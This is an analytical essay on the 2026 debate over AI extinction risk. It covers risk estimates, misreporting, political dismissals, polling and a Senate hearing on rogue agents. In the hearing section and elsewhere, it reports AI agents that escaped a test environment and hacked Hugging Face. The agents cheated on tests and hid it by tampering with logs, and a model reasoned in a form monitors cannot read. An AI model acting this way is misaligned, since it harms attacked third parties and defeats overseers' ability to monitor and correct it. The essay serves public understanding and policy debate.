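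The lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence is a reason to worry, but it isn't enough to calculate the probability of extinction. That requires estimating at least four probabilities: that developers build superintelligence within the decade, that they have not solved alignment when they do, that they then lose control of it, and that it kills everyone. Multiplying invented values of 60%, 50%, 70% and 50% gives 10.5%, while 40%, 30%, 50% and 20% gives 1.2%. A sensible person could hold either set, and Hubinger did not say in his post which values he would use.

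Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to publishing such a number at all. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hubinger can't check the figure the way weather forecasters can check theirs, by seeing whether it rains on a tenth of the days to which they gave a 10% chance.

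Gold has identified a problem with how audiences hear the figure, but banning numbers would not solve it. The alternative is "could", which covers everything from one in a million to near certainty. "More than 10%" at least lets readers see that Hubinger disagrees with somebody who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. He could have avoided most of the false precision by adding a range and his estimates for each step.

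Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that the estimate was "not unreasonable". His agreement shows that Hubinger is not alone, but it adds no measurement, and both men may be relying on the same arguments.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although climate change had always worried him more. He didn't know how worried to be about extinction, but he wanted more people to think about it seriously. He wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. If the reduction is a tenth of a percentage point, this figure is the same whether the starting risk is 10% or 1%. But nobody has shown that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much.

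Coxon's claim was mostly about what people in the industry believe, so it is easier to support. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, both confirmed it. Three people can't speak for everyone building AI, but paddo quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Coxon overreached when he wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* mentions continued greenhouse gas emissions and a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal as rival dangers.

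### How the warnings changed in the retelling

Between them, different outlets changed the speaker, the lower bound and the deadline in Hubinger's sentence. Maxwell's headline changed "greater than 10%" to 10%, and the summary below it added "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the sentence that Fortune quotes. If there were an even chance of proper safeguards, and they removed the danger completely, a 10% risk without them would be a 5% risk overall.

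The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's 10% estimate with Coxon's name and date. Coxon had written about the end of the decade without giving a probability, and Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. The headline's claim is much stronger than Hubinger's, because at a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years comes to about 4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 comes to about 22% over ten years. The body of the article gets the attribution right. Paddo's summary made a similar mistake by giving Hubinger's estimate as "over 10% this decade".

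Other changes affected the people more than the number. Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger as a former employee, which made him sound like a second whistleblower, when he was a senior employee who still worked at the company. The computer scientist Cal Newport used the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, although Hubinger had expressed a fear rather than an intention to harm anyone. Newport may have been making the moral point that a company which believes this and carries on is behaving much as if it had made a threat, but the headline alone does not convey that argument.

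Oddly, critics also added consciousness to the warnings. The technology writer Karl Bode wrote that Coxon believed software could soon gain "full human-level awareness". In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) also described Hubinger's figure as the chance that software "goes sentient" and kills everyone. The Turkish news site Harici reported that people replying to Coxon insisted a text prediction model would not wipe out humanity by becoming conscious.

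The warnings did not depend on AI being conscious. An agent can break into a server or resist being switched off whether or not it experiences anything. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone having to decide whether they were conscious. Adding awareness to the warnings makes the danger much easier to dismiss, because "software is not sentient" then looks like a complete answer, although it addresses only the version of the danger shown in films.

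### The hoax

Trump also described the danger as it appears in films. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him as saying he was exposing the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Amodei had warned about a botnet, which doesn't require physical robots. None of the posts that the news agencies quoted disputed a step in Amodei's argument, such as whether a later swarm would be more capable or whether defenders could remove it.

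Trump put the warnings in the same category as the "Global Warming Scam" and the inquiry into Russia's links with his 2016 campaign, but these are very different kinds of claim. The Russia inquiry was about what particular people had already done, so investigators could look for documents and witnesses. They did not establish a criminal conspiracy between the campaign and Russia. Global warming is a measured trend with a well-understood cause. Extinction by AI is a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Even if Trump had been right about the other two, voters could not infer from this that he was right about AI.

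He suggested that the people who wanted guardrails on AI had also warned about climate change. Naming them and checking their predictions would have been a fair test of their judgement, and the result would probably have favoured them, because the planet has warmed.

In the same series of posts, Trump credited his administration with having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. If so, at least one AI danger was real enough for the government to act on. His remark about a strong president also implies some danger, since a hoax would not require a guardrail. Trump could serve as that guardrail only until his term ends in January 2029, 28 months after the posts, while Hubinger's estimate covers 120 months.

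David Sacks, still one of Trump's main advisers on AI, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks had also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a usually hostile name for someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe.

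Sacks then suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). This is a claim about past events, so evidence could settle it. Messages between Coxon and a campaign group would support it, as would a payment or a draft of the thread written by someone else. Hubinger's quick reply and Amodei's essay four days later are equally consistent with a plan and with colleagues reacting to the biggest news story their company had ever been in.

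The best public evidence about motive weighs against the charge of a hoax. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is his own account, and money isn't the only possible motive, but it answers the most common suspicion, that the thread was an advertisement by someone who held shares. Proof that the resignation was orchestrated would damage Coxon's credibility, but his statements could still be true, since such proof would not be evidence about what a future swarm can do.

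Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown. Trump phoned him on 14 September during an on-stage interview at a conference run by Sacks's podcast, and the two agreed over speakerphone that there was too much alarm. Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang knows a great deal about how fast computing power is growing, which helps in judging when dangerous AI might arrive, but helps less in judging whether anyone could control it. He also sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so it is reasonable to ask for his argument, though his financial interest doesn't make him wrong. Critics who treat Amodei's shares as proof of bad faith should be equally suspicious of Huang's, and vice versa.

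### Ruin or profit

In one post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks had been arguing since 2025 that Anthropic stirred up fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. Taken at face value, these charges conflict, because Anthropic wouldn't benefit from regulation that bankrupted it.

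There are ways to reconcile them. Trump wrote "if strongly implemented", so the executives might be asking for strong rules in public while expecting weak ones that suit them. They might hope to profit from the talk, for instance through a higher share price, long before any law takes effect. Or they might have misjudged how the rules would affect them. Neither Trump nor Sacks set out any such theory of what the executives expect.

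Amodei's essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that he doesn't expect financial ruin. He also acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. This understates the difficulty, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A government-approved slowdown that kept today's leaders ahead could be worth a lot to them. The essay therefore undermines Trump's claim about bankruptcy and lends some support to the charge of regulatory capture.

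It would also have financial costs, however. Shares slipped on the morning of 14 September as investors considered how a slower build-out would affect demand for chips and data centres. A simple answer to Trump's question, which he didn't consider, is that the executives may believe what they say. People sometimes ask for costly rules because they are frightened. Fear would explain the executives' request, but it would not show that the danger is as large as they think.

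### Critics who did not need a hoax

Several writers on the left attacked the warnings in the same week without defending Trump. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whether or not the executives are sincere, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient way" for them to avoid known harms, including data centres and military uses. She finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

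The timing fits her theory, but a simpler explanation is that the warnings came two weeks after the full reports on the July attack. The distraction objection, which critics had been making since 2023, implies that attention would move away from data centres, but Trump's did not. He complained of a single conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers", as if the two kinds of opponent were helping each other.

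Bode's main argument is better than his remarks about sentience. He thinks the deadlier problem is that American regulators no longer function, and he complains that the words "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared in a week of doomsday coverage. He accepts that criminals could use agents to design biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast. His point about regulators would matter even more if Hubinger were right, because any rule Amodei wants would need a working agency to enforce it, yet Bode treats his worry as competing with theirs.

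His account of July is less convincing. He writes that the hacking software did what its makers had programmed it to do, but many of the agents had noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

*Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) first appeared on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. It accused executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" while Anthropic prepared to sell shares at a valuation of trillions of dollars. Stoller offered the coming sale as context, not proof, and it is ambiguous evidence because a warning of extinction might persuade investors either that the product is powerful or that governments are about to restrict it. An editor's note on a later reprint adds that Altman had called an OpenAI share sale "ill-advised" at that moment, which would be a strange thing to say if the warnings were meant to promote one.

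Stoller also objects that the companies that build AI were asking to decide how the public should govern it, which he thinks is the more immediate danger. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives. Amodei's plan, published the next day, partly supports it, because AI companies would set common standards among themselves and admit inspectors voluntarily. But Amodei also asked governments to require the same inspections of his competitors, and a government that did so could write the terms itself. Stoller's argument is therefore a reason to want legislation soon, a position closer to Hubinger's than to Trump's.

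Michael Lind (2026) drew the opposite lesson in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, arguing that rushed regulation is bad and that there is no "one" AI to regulate. He wants laws to treat AI as a tool in particular fields, such as medicine, commerce and national security, and thinks existing laws, with some modification, can cover most of what is needed. This approach is sensible for a biased hiring program or a faulty diagnostic tool, because the agency that knows hiring or medicine is likely to write the better rule.

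This approach works badly for an escaped agent, which does not belong to any field. The July agents were taking a test inside a software company when they attacked another company, and it is hard to say which specialised agency should have been watching. Criminal law is also difficult to apply, because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI did. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, and the threat of such lawsuits might make developers more careful. That deterrent weakens as the possible damage grows beyond what a company could pay, and no courts would be left to hear a case after an extinction.

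Lind's headline comparison with Covid-19 is also weaker than it seems. The disease killed millions, and people still argue about lockdowns and school closures. If AI is like Covid, the danger is real and governments may respond badly, which is close to what many safety researchers fear.

He presents Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as agreeing that existing law is adequate. But in the post he quotes, Khan wrote that there is no exemption for AI in the laws already on the books, and then that "we can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws." Trump wanted to rely on existing law instead of new rules.

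### What past forecasts can show

In October the science writer Philip Ball made a broader case, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He writes that journalists repeated Coxon's and Hubinger's claims because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. He also counts the industry's failed predictions against it. His point about expertise is sound as far as it goes, since training models teaches researchers what the models can do but little about how armies, banks or legislatures would respond if one escaped human control.

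Failed predictions about AI are easy to find. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five prominent forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as misses. Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Amodei expected it to write 90% of code by 2025, Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman expected agents to join the workforce. All four men issued or supported the September warnings. However, the site chooses the most publicized predictions, and five is a small sample.

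In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked a wider set of forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's score for AI on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
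| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, according to the median of over 1,000 researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effect on employment and economic output, according to most forecasters | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

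Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that anyone who assumed that what these executives promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted fairly well.

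That weakens Ball's argument about failed predictions. Amodei, Altman and Musk missed their dates, but they were closer than the people who thought those dates absurd. The same rule would stretch the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning about the internet to as much as 36, or until September 2029. A government that had dismissed the original date as hype would still have only three years to prepare.

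Other scorecards give more mixed results than Todd's. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly good, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. But the forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low, and hacking was the ability that mattered most in July. Some well-informed people expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure later revised to 75%.

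Todd's scoring covers benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work, but no forecasts of takeover or extinction. His results make it more plausible that developers will build superintelligence within Hubinger's decade, which is one of the four things Hubinger had to estimate. They are not evidence about whether alignment will fail or what an uncontrolled system would do, and someone who forecasts mathematics scores well may forecast those outcomes badly.

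Waiting will not settle the matter either. Suppose Hubinger puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives. Hubinger gave that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only 1.11 to 1. That would hardly change a fair-minded person's view of who had judged the risk better. We would learn much more, and sooner, from progress on intermediate questions, such as whether agents can survive a serious attempt to remove them.

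### "Time has run out"

On the morning of Trump's posts, *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) declared that denial was no longer tenable. Futrelle compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because someone who sees one can be fairly sure there are others. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reported four cases and Meta reported one. On 11 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also uploaded the RubyGems packages, but insisted that their actions were "benign".

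The cockroach comparison fits escapes well. Companies had missed or not disclosed a number of them, and each disclosure made it more reasonable to expect another. But even many escapes would still be far from extinction, so the comparison does not extend to it. Futrelle also says that all 1,200 agents on the message board coordinated the attack, when about 700 took part.

"Denier" comes from the climate debate, where it describes people who reject measurements. By September it fit anyone who claimed that agents do not escape or that the incidents were invented. It did not fit Gold, who rejected a numerical estimate, or Lind, who rejected a kind of law. Futrelle advised readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively, and the summer's evidence supports aggressive regulation better than it supports fear. Legislators could require companies to report escapes and act on alarms without agreeing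 on whether the chance of extinction was 10% or close to zero.

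## Late September to December 2026: polls, hearings and new warnings

From 13 to 15 September, the London company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico, asking how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. President Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September, while the poll was under way. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. A Chinese-language article from Russian state media, Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), reports that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% or so gave no answer.

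These figures can be correctly added up in different ways, and news outlets reported different totals. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* added the top three answers and got 63%, which The Express Tribune rounded up to "about two-thirds". Sputnik also counted the people who saw a small risk, and got 78%. Counting only "almost certain" and "significant" would have given 37%.

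Some headlines also changed what the answers meant. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented an estimate of risk as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented it as terror. Public First had asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it, and people can think a risk is significant without being afraid of it.

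### Concerned, likely, some risk

Other pollsters asked about much the same danger and got very different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. Before the summer's escapes, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 27% of voters thought extinction likely. A year earlier, the campaign group Demand Progress had commissioned a broader question about dangerous uses of AI for its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025).

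| Poll | Date | People asked | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | 6–11 September 2025 | 2,000 adults | AI could be used dangerously in the next few years | 63% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
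| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

An invented group of 100 people shows how the same opinions can produce such different results. Twenty think there is no chance that AI will destroy humanity, 30 put the chance at 1%, 25 at 10%, 15 at 30% and 10 at 70%. If a pollster asks whether there is some risk, 80 say yes. If the pollster asks whether there is at least a moderate risk, and people take that to mean 10% or more, 50 say yes. Only 10 say the outcome is likely.

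"Concerned" is harder to place on that scale because it describes a feeling. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may worry more than someone who puts it at 30%. Quinnipiac also reports the concern as being that future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which a person can accept without expecting anyone to die. The 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) used "fear" for both groups.

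Demand Progress asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave as examples developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, and blackmailing users. "Could" is easy to agree with, and the examples brought frightening outcomes to mind just before people answered. The 63% who said yes happen to match the 63% in the Politico poll, but a campaigner who compared the two figures would be comparing belief in possible misuse with belief in a risk of extinction.

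Conditions in a poll question also affect what the answers mean. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would significantly harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A person who is confident that developers will use proper safeguards can agree and still expect no harm.

The range of choices also changes the apparent support for a policy, so senators who support or oppose a pause can each quote a favourable figure. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted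 to slow development rather than stop it.

The CBS poll found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. The two findings are consistent, since people can worry about both dangers but more about one. Quinnipiac's finding is more useful to a legislator who has to decide which danger to deal with first.

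### Had the warnings changed anyone's mind?

The 27% of June and the 63% of mid-September come from different questions, so they don't show that the resignations, Amodei's essay and the attack on Hugging Face more than doubled the number of worried people. The nearest equivalent to "likely" in the Politico poll lies somewhere between the 17% who said "almost certain" and the 37% who said at least "significant", and 27% is in the middle of that range. The two polls are therefore consistent with either hardly any change or a fairly large one.

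Public opinion of AI was already worsening before the warnings. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, with the sharpest change among young adults. A poll taken in late September would probably have found more worry than one from 2025 even if nobody had resigned.

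Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, and the results barely changed. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. This is some evidence against a general shift in opinion about AI, but people could easily become more worried about extinction without changing their minds about daily life.

To measure the effect of the warnings, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question before and after, and compare them with similar people who had missed the news. There can't have been many people who had missed it by mid-September. Some people answered the Politico poll before Trump's posts and others after, so it may reflect both the warnings and the president's dismissal of them.

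### How party divided the answers

The parties differed less over whether there was a danger than over what to do about it. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's voters. On pausing development, the gap was 14 points, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters in favour. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October and reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). That poll compared party supporters rather than past voters and came weeks after Trump's posts, so it is only tentative evidence of a widening gap.

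The division between liberals and conservatives is fairly new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Conservatives' level of concern had barely changed, even though many of the politicians they support had argued against AI regulation for more than a year.

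Most people also had not accepted the charge that the warnings were a marketing trick. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in those same leaders, but people can believe the leaders' fears are sincere without wanting them to make the decisions about AI.

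Support for safety rules crossed party lines when pollsters described them in general terms. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. The result was much closer when Public First asked people to choose between the two aims. According to Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead.

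### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on the summer's attacks. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". OpenAI had avoided the word "rogue" in its first account of what happened.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators what had happened. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) wrote that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 had joined the message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The last two figures, and the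 groups they describe, match the August investigation, but the first is lower than the "tens of thousands" reported there. The difference affects the estimated share of agents that misbehaved, since 700 is 7% of 10,000 but only about 2% of 30,000.

Painter also said that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. He told the senators that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal", by which he meant cheating without getting caught. Clipped from the recording, that sentence could sound as if the agents had been planning to seize power.

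The senators had much less evidence when they asked how common such incidents were. They could not infer that from the seven hundred attackers in one incident, and Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that companies may never report many incidents. Painter asked for more public disclosure of both incidents and what the most advanced models can do (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Even the best-documented case had gaps, since METR's investigation with Redwood Research had not covered the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

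Other witnesses went beyond past events and made forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo described the group that attacked Hugging Face as "about a thousand strong", a round number between the 700 attackers and the 1,200 on the board. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told the senators that if companies automated AI research, they would have swarms hundreds of times larger. He guessed there was a 50% chance of such automation by the end of 2028. He gave a condition, a probability and a date, which is more than most people in this debate provide. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, left out the condition and wrote that the companies' reliance on AI-written code "will eventually produce" the larger swarms.

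The number of agents is also only part of the danger. Several hundred thousand of a company's agents might do their jobs while 700 others break into another company. Kokotajlo's stronger argument was about supervision. He compared people in an automated laboratory to a board of directors that relies on its employees, all of them AIs, to explain what is happening.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replied, "Minus 12 months." He explained that researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, in ways they did not fully understand. That is a real problem for anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning, and Hobbhahn said that nobody had a reliable solution. But the problem is less severe than his short answer suggests,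 because investigators could read enough of the July agents' messages and reasoning to reconstruct most of what they did.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment from hackers, gave the least dramatic testimony. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on such equipment, not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack. He gave the example of an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the utility's controls and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well.

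### What the senators did with it

Hawley used the evidence to argue for liability. He said he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but was deeply worried about cyberattacks, so his case did not depend on the more disputed claim of extinction. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him comparing agents to any other product. He argued that a company that recklessly makes an agent should be responsible if the agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. He also mocked executives who say their product is out of control and then, in his telling, add, "But we're not responsible for it."

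His Republican colleagues mostly talked about China. Rick Scott repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, and Joni Ernst warned that if America paused, China would not. Ernst's objection to a pause has little force against Hawley's bill, under which a company could keep developing AI as fast as it liked but would pay if its agents broke into somebody's computers. Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the premise, asking why the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy.

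Hawley's idea could fill a legal gap, because hacking laws usually require proof of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. As far as anyone knows, the July attack caused none of these, so the strictest rule he proposed would probably not have covered it. The day before the hearing, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law, seeking an order against further intrusions rather than money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

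Sam Altman did not attend. Hawley said Altman had declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

### Bills, a promise and a campaign

Members of Congress proposed several remedies between July and early October, each aimed at a different part of the danger.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
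|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems |
| Independent audits | Six House members from both parties | Make auditors accredited by the Commerce Department check the security of the most powerful models |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack |
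| Limit on advanced AI | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition |

The Center for AI Safety links the first of these to the summer's incidents, though OpenAI already had the ability that the bill would require. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a further power that would let federal authorities halt models, but it would help only if someone told them what was happening. Audits are more relevant to what went wrong in July, since an auditor might have noticed that agents could reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Sanders and Casar's bill targets future systems. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that Congress should add limits on what agents may do in the real world, which regulators could enforce more easily than a limit on intelligence.

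Sanders had also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted them with the company executives who had dominated the Senate's 2023 AI forums, and said the three had no direct stake in the rules. They had no AI products to sell, but Tegmark had spent years campaigning for stricter limits. The article also noted that Congress had discussed AI for three years without passing a federal law.

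The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, two weeks after Trump's posts about a hoax, he and House Speaker Mike Johnson met privately with AI executives. Several of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which says that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and sets out controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", endorsing precautions against a danger he had recently said was invented. The phrase implies that no court could enforce the commitment, and Kim warned the next day against relying on "empty declarations".

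AI featured in the campaign for the November elections largely through data centres, which Fortune's report on the Associated Press poll describes as prominent in major races. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) found opposition to them of roughly 70% or more among women, white voters, people over 65 and Democrats, and quoted the pollster Daron Shaw calling that opposition "a short-term win" for candidates. Talking Points Memo argued that hostility to data centres and fear of extinction were separate sources of opposition to AI. The two offered candidates different opportunities, because a candidate can promise to stop a data centre in the district and voters can see whether it is built.

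Belief in the danger did not make AI a priority for many voters, at least in June. In the poll that Jain reported, 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Jain's headline that such voters "don't care" goes too far, because a person limited to two choices may care a great deal about a third issue. A voter might also care but doubt that an election would change anything.

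Neither party had much to gain from the issue. Respondents to NBC's March poll trusted neither party to handle AI. In the October poll, few people thought either party had an advantage on AI, though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. One October respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* when he talked about AI, but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

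### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Trump and Sacks had attacked Anthropic's warnings as false or self-serving, but the statement accepted the warnings and accused the company of racing to be the first to build the self-improving AI it warned against. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The same centre had written the 2023 sentence about extinction that Amodei signed.

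The statement takes its premises from Anthropic. Its signatories did not have to prove that self-improving AI is dangerous, because the company had said so, and readers could check that it was building such systems. This allowed people who agree on little else to sign. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Tegmark as well as Steven Pinker, who had mocked takeover stories in 2018. But Anthropic could stop contradicting itself by either halting its research or ending its warnings. Tegmark wants it to halt the research, while some of the other signatories would presumably be happy for it to end the warnings.

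Anthropic has long argued that its position is not contradictory because, if other companies will build powerful AI anyway, the world is safer with a careful developer among the leaders. This defence assumes that rivals would not slow down if Anthropic did, and that its influence on safety outweighs the extra speed it adds to the race. Outsiders can dispute both claims. The company's February decision to drop its promise to pause alone makes the second harder to believe, because that promise was one of the clearest ways it could differ from its competitors. Amodei's call in September for everyone to slow down together is consistent with that decision, but it leaves Anthropic racing until the others agree.

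"Not a safe AI company" is also ambiguous. It can mean that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, but the inconsistency is no evidence of that. It can also mean that Anthropic falls short of an absolute standard, which many of the signatories might say of every leading developer. A company that never mentions the danger can't contradict itself about it, however recklessly it behaves. If critics punish only the contradiction, executives may learn to keep quiet about the risks.

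### A warning without the details

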